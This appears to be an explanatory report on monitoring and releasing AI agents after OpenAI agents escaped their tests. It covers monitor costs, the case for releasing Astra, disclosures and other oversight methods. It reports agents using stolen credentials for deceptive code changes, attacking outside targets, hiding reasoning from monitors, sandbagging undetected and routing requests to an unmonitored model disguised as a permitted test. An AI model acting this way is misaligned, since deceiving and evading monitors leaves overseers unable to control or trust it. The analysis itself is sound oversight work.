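Both claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But they come from OpenAI, which tested its tools already knowing what the agents had done, and the independent investigation did not cover how effective its safeguards were. A model like Astra, which writes less and leaves out more, might also give a monitor less to find.

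OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the missed chances back to late May. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, staff knew that the agents had taken over the package store, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the importance of the message board. OpenAI might therefore have failed to act on another alert too.

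OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show within half an hour that the alert is false. This rule addresses this weakness more directly than a better monitor would. On 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test could continue, but under the new rule they would have had to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

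The rule is practical only if few severe alerts are false. If 92% of them were false, as in the base-rate example, staff would interrupt harmless work about eleven times for every real problem, and they might start dismissing alerts too quickly.

Monitoring would also have had fewer attacks to detect if the agents had run with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. In preliminary experiments, these reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than a factor of 100.

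### Delay, computing cost and reviewers' time

Checking every action before it happens slows an agent down. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and each check takes three seconds, the checks add ten minutes. If the monitor checks only calls that need extra permissions, and there are ten of them, the checks add 30 seconds. But the operator then has to decide in advance which calls are risky, and would probably not have included creating a folder in a package store.

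Monitors also have to read a lot of text. The agent in the earlier example wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning at each of ten steps, which cost $0.50 in total. At $2 per million input tokens, a monitor that reads all the reasoning once at the end costs $0.10. If it instead rereads the reasoning so far before every tool call, it reads 275,000 tokens and costs $0.55, more than the reasoning itself. Discounts for repeated input would lower that figure, while tool results and the monitor's own reasoning would raise it. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company, and describes the computing cost for outside customers only as "significant".

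Reviewers' time can cost more than computing. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 1,089 flags in the base-rate example, the review takes about 180 hours, including 167 spent on false alarms. A second monitor can reduce this time. If it rechecks every flag, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers receive 81 real flags and 50 false ones, which take about 22 hours. However, nine more bad runs go undetected, for a total of 19 out of 100. The second monitor would also save less time if it made the same mistakes as the first.

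Ranking flags by severity also helps. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags, while 13.6% of the tasks, or about 7,400, had minor flags for problems such as overstated confidence. A person could read the 34 serious cases in a day, but 7,400 are too many to read carefully, so reviewers would have to check a sample of the minor flags to find out whether the monitor had underrated any.

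A serious incident can produce more transcripts than people can review in the time available. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, about $300 per transcript, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading.

Sol was often unreliable. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, Sol's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to check, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying than it looked because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

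## Deciding whether a model is safe to release

Monitors and reviewers miss some problems, so a developer also has to decide whether a model should be used at all. OpenAI had to make this decision about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

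### OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra

The case for release, summarised in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), rests on four premises:

1. A model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers and users intend, does more to prevent harm than monitoring does.
2. Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. Astra evades monitors mainly when researchers tell it to, and can't hide the reasoning that a difficult task requires.
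4. Monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools adds another layer of protection.

Alignment comes first partly because a monitor can act too late. The monitor that OpenAI runs for outside customers works at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor pauses the conversation.

Most of the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from tests of its behaviour. The table gives some of OpenAI's published results.

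| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

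OpenAI built several of these tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on them. The gap in serious flags is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally likely to receive one, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

To test whether Astra can hide complex reasoning, OpenAI gave it programming work and a secret mathematics problem that it needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected this every time. In another test, researchers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's own systems without being detected. Astra often got past a monitor that read only its reasoning, but almost never past a sensitive one that also read its actions.

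The added monitoring doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the newer interface have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them but can't link them into a single run or pause the conversation.

### Objections to the argument

Models often suspect that they are in a test, and may behave better because of it. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

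This deals well with suspicion that a model writes in its trace, but it can't rule out suspicion that the model leaves out. Unwritten suspicion is a bigger concern for Astra because Astra writes less.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

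The UK's AISI found worse behaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by using fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

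Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might have held back in a real one. This is only limited reassurance, because a model can also mistake a real environment for a fake one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

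The monitor also counted serious flags by reading traces, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. But if both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra's serious misbehaviour at less than half the rate it caught Sol's (34 ÷ 73 = 47%). A drop that large seems unlikely when nobody had told Astra to hide anything, and the attack on the planted target can be detected without a trace. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

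However, Astra may hide without being told to. In one test, researchers ordered it to attack the planted target and told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained none. A monitor that also read the actions caught every attack.

The limit on hidden reasoning may also be looser than it sounds, because a model could use its trace openly for the innocent parts of a harmful task, such as working out how a program behaves, and leave out only the task's purpose.

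The most serious gap concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When researchers told Astra to fail programming tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged only 2.1% of the failures. OpenAI says that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The company uses capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately failed these tests, but relying on their results now requires more trust in the model.

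### The strongest case on each side

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early results with reasoning models in 2023 convinced him that machines smarter than people would arrive within his lifetime. According to a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. Mowshowitz also reports him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, but that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination.

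TNW reports that Pachocki also warned of "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He presumably worries that if competitors believe OpenAI has given up on readable reasoning, they will have less reason to preserve it in their own models.

The best argument for his side is that a better-behaved model can be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, would take 1,000 seriously harmful actions over some period, and monitors would catch 90% of them, leaving 100 uncaught. If Astra took 470, roughly in line with the simulation, its monitors could miss 21% of them and still leave only about 99 uncaught.

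Even if this arithmetic is correct, critics can object that it gives every missed action the same weight. When OpenAI tested the models on software similar to OpenAI's own defences, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. A single attack by Astra that its monitors missed could therefore do far more damage than a missed action by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics also object to the trend towards models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI has not confirmed the report that Astra repeats some of its layers. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, but expects it to decline as models become more capable. The strongest form of the critics' worry applies even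 if Astra isn't dangerous. If OpenAI accepts each release because it behaves a little better than the last, the company could lose the means of checking that behaviour without ever making one clearly bad decision.

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Winter and Cullen O'Keefe also object on legal grounds that AI people can't monitor undermines accountability. A court or regulator investigating an agent would want to know why it acted as it did, and would have less evidence without a reasoning trace.

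OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it. The argument for releasing Astra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol is reasonable, but it would be much weaker for a successor that was even harder to monitor.

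### Five disclosures

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Davies and Bearman have since proposed five specific disclosures, chosen from 21 candidates that they scored on criteria such as how much each would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it. They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks.

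| Disclosure | Question | What the developer would provide | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Does the model still need written reasoning for complex work? | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can a person read the reasoning? | Average legibility from 0 to 4, for several types of task | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer? | Scores on several tests, each for a different kind of unfaithfulness | Partial |
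| Detection | Does the monitoring system catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Partial |
| Uplift | How much do traces add to monitoring? | Results for monitors that read actions, traces or both | Full |

The order of the list matters because a failure early on undermines the later items. For example, a high legibility score means little if the model does its important reasoning without writing it down.

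Uplift needs the most care to interpret. Suppose a monitor that reads only actions catches 70 of 100 harmful runs, and one that also reads traces catches 90, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the figures for the next model are 80 and 85, the uplift falls to 5 points, partly because the first monitor catches more runs and partly because the second catches fewer. OpenAI's scores for Astra showed both changes. A developer should therefore publish each monitor's result as well as the difference.

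The audit shows what is missing across the industry, but it can't be used to rank the companies. A "partial" mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, reported the result in a research paper instead of a safety report, or gave summaries in place of raw data. The companies also use different tests, and outsiders can't repeat most of them. Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the audit.

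Their list deliberately leaves out the causes of lower monitorability, such as training that penalises suspicious traces, because companies are reluctant to reveal their training methods and outsiders would struggle to verify claims about them. A company could therefore make all five disclosures without mentioning that it had accidentally graded traces.

Davies and Bearman describe two other proposals that go further in this respect. Greenblatt and others want externally verified figures for the longest computation a model can do without readable steps. Shah and Dragan want developers who move away from written reasoning to show that their models have not become harder to monitor.

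Disclosure also can't stop a release. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's openness about Astra drew heavy criticism, but the company released the model anyway. They conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### What the EU code requires

According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send a Model Report to the AI Office, an EU regulator, by the time a model reaches the market. The report must cover the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. It must also include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work.

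Five samples can help a regulator understand a test and spot careless grading, but they are very unlikely to reveal rare misbehaviour. In a test like OpenAI's simulation, five random samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including one of Astra's seriously flagged runs. A regulator also couldn't tell from inputs and outputs alone whether the reasoning is readable or faithful. The five disclosures would help it check this, particularly if the AI Office could see raw traces.

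### What could replace readable reasoning

UK AISI interviewed 25 experts about the future of oversight. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four things people can inspect: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other agents. AISI concludes that current methods largely work but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer methods aren't ready to compensate.

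Action monitoring checks what a model does, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. It can be combined with control measures that block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again. The experts disagreed about whether this would be enough to prevent harm.

Monitoring catches plainly harmful actions, such as the attacks on the planted target, but is much weaker against sandbagging. A model can also disguise an action by describing it misleadingly. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored model. It presented the change as a small, permitted test alongside genuine work, and a monitor that could read everything allowed it.

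**Reading a model's activations**, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text, could reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. OpenAI already uses classifiers that look for activation patterns associated with dangerous content. If a classifier finds one, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model.

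Other tools translate the activations into sentences that a person or another model can read. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic has made this work more urgent because its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers have found it very difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translation is proving more practical, and some of the company's production monitors already rely on it. Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

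Translations of a model's internal activity into words can also be unfaithful. If a tool translates some activity as "the model suspects a test", researchers need independent evidence that the translation is right. They could plant a fact in the model that the tool can't get from anywhere else and check whether the tool finds it, but they have no known answer to check against when the tool describes the model's own motives. For now, as with a reasoning trace, a worrying translation is stronger evidence of a problem than a reassuring one is of safety.

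**Limits on permissions** don't depend on knowing what a model is thinking. An agent that hasn't been given a database password can't use it to delete the database, whatever its reasoning trace contains. But operators have to choose the limits well and enforce them. AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

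The configuration mistake behind Anthropic's own four incidents shows that operators also need to test their restrictions. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it missed another set of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If operators tried to reach an outside address before each test, it would take far less work than searching transcripts afterwards.

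None of these methods is yet enough on its own to support a safety case, so developers combine them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These safeguards include monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes.

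Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

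The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning matters for later models because a model's limited ability is a temporary safeguard. A company that relies on that safeguard has to make the case again whenever its models improve.

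### Two deployments compared

Organisations that use a model face a smaller version of the same decision. Suppose a tutoring company runs a homework helper that answers teenagers' mathematics questions and has a calculator as its only tool. Suppose also that an online shop runs an agent that repairs faults in its live website and can read logs, change code and reach the customer database. The settings below are suggestions, and the figures after the table are invented except where they come from OpenAI's simulation.

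| Choice | Homework helper | Agent with production access |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low, then high if the calculator disagrees with the answer | High for planning and changes, low for reading logs |
| Trace retention | None; keep questions and answers for 30 days | Keep traces, actions and results for a year, with restricted access |
| Monitoring | Screen every answer for harmful content and check a weekly sample for mistakes | Check every change before it runs and monitor the whole run |
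| Human approval | None for individual answers | Required for deployments, deletions, new permissions and use of passwords |
| Stopping rules | Stop at a token limit or when the question lacks information; refer a student in distress to a trusted adult | Pause on a severe alert until someone shows that it is false; stop at a spending limit or after a refused action |

The helper's main risk is a wrong explanation, so the company should spend its money on accuracy. Suppose the helper answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 3,000 wrong at low reasoning effort. Adding 5,000 tokens of reasoning to every question, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $5,000 a month. Adding them only to 5,000 questions that the calculator check flags as doubtful would cost $250. If that corrected 1,500 answers, each correction would cost about 17 cents.

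Human approval would be impractical, because even at one minute per answer it would take almost 1,700 hours a month. Keeping traces would create a store of teenagers' private information with little benefit, since the helper can't take actions that would need investigating. Students can check the working in the answer itself.

The agent can do lasting damage. If it handles 10,000 tasks a month and misbehaves as often as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, it will take about six seriously objectionable actions a month. If the approval rules stop 80% of them and the monitor stops 75% of the rest, about 0.3 a month will get through, or one every three months. At $10,000 each, the expected loss falls from about $63,000 a month to $3,000. Reviewing 500 requests at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, which costs $2,500 at $60 an hour, far less than the losses approval prevents.

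This calculation assumes that the person and the monitor make different mistakes. They may make the same mistake if both believe the agent's reassuring description. The reviewer should therefore see the exact command and what it will change before reading the agent's explanation. The shop should also give the agent temporary passwords that work only for the current task and keep a backup of the database that the agent can't reach.

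If the shop uses a closed model, the traces it keeps will be encrypted. If that model is from OpenAI, the shop should choose an interface that lets OpenAI's monitor pause the agent, and it should send the alerts to an on-call engineer.

The shop might also choose GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra. It has much less control over its traces and did not start hiding its reasoning when researchers mentioned a monitor. But it followed improper instructions on the message board in 11% of runs, while Astra never did. The shop could use GPT-6 Sol for tasks that involve no messages from outsiders, and test both models on old faults before giving either one access to the live site.

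These choices should change when the model's permissions change. If the tutoring company lets the helper record marks or email parents, those actions need approval and a log, even though the helper's purpose is still to answer homework questions. If the shop limits its agent to reading error logs that contain no customer data, it can drop the approval step and keep the records for a much shorter time.
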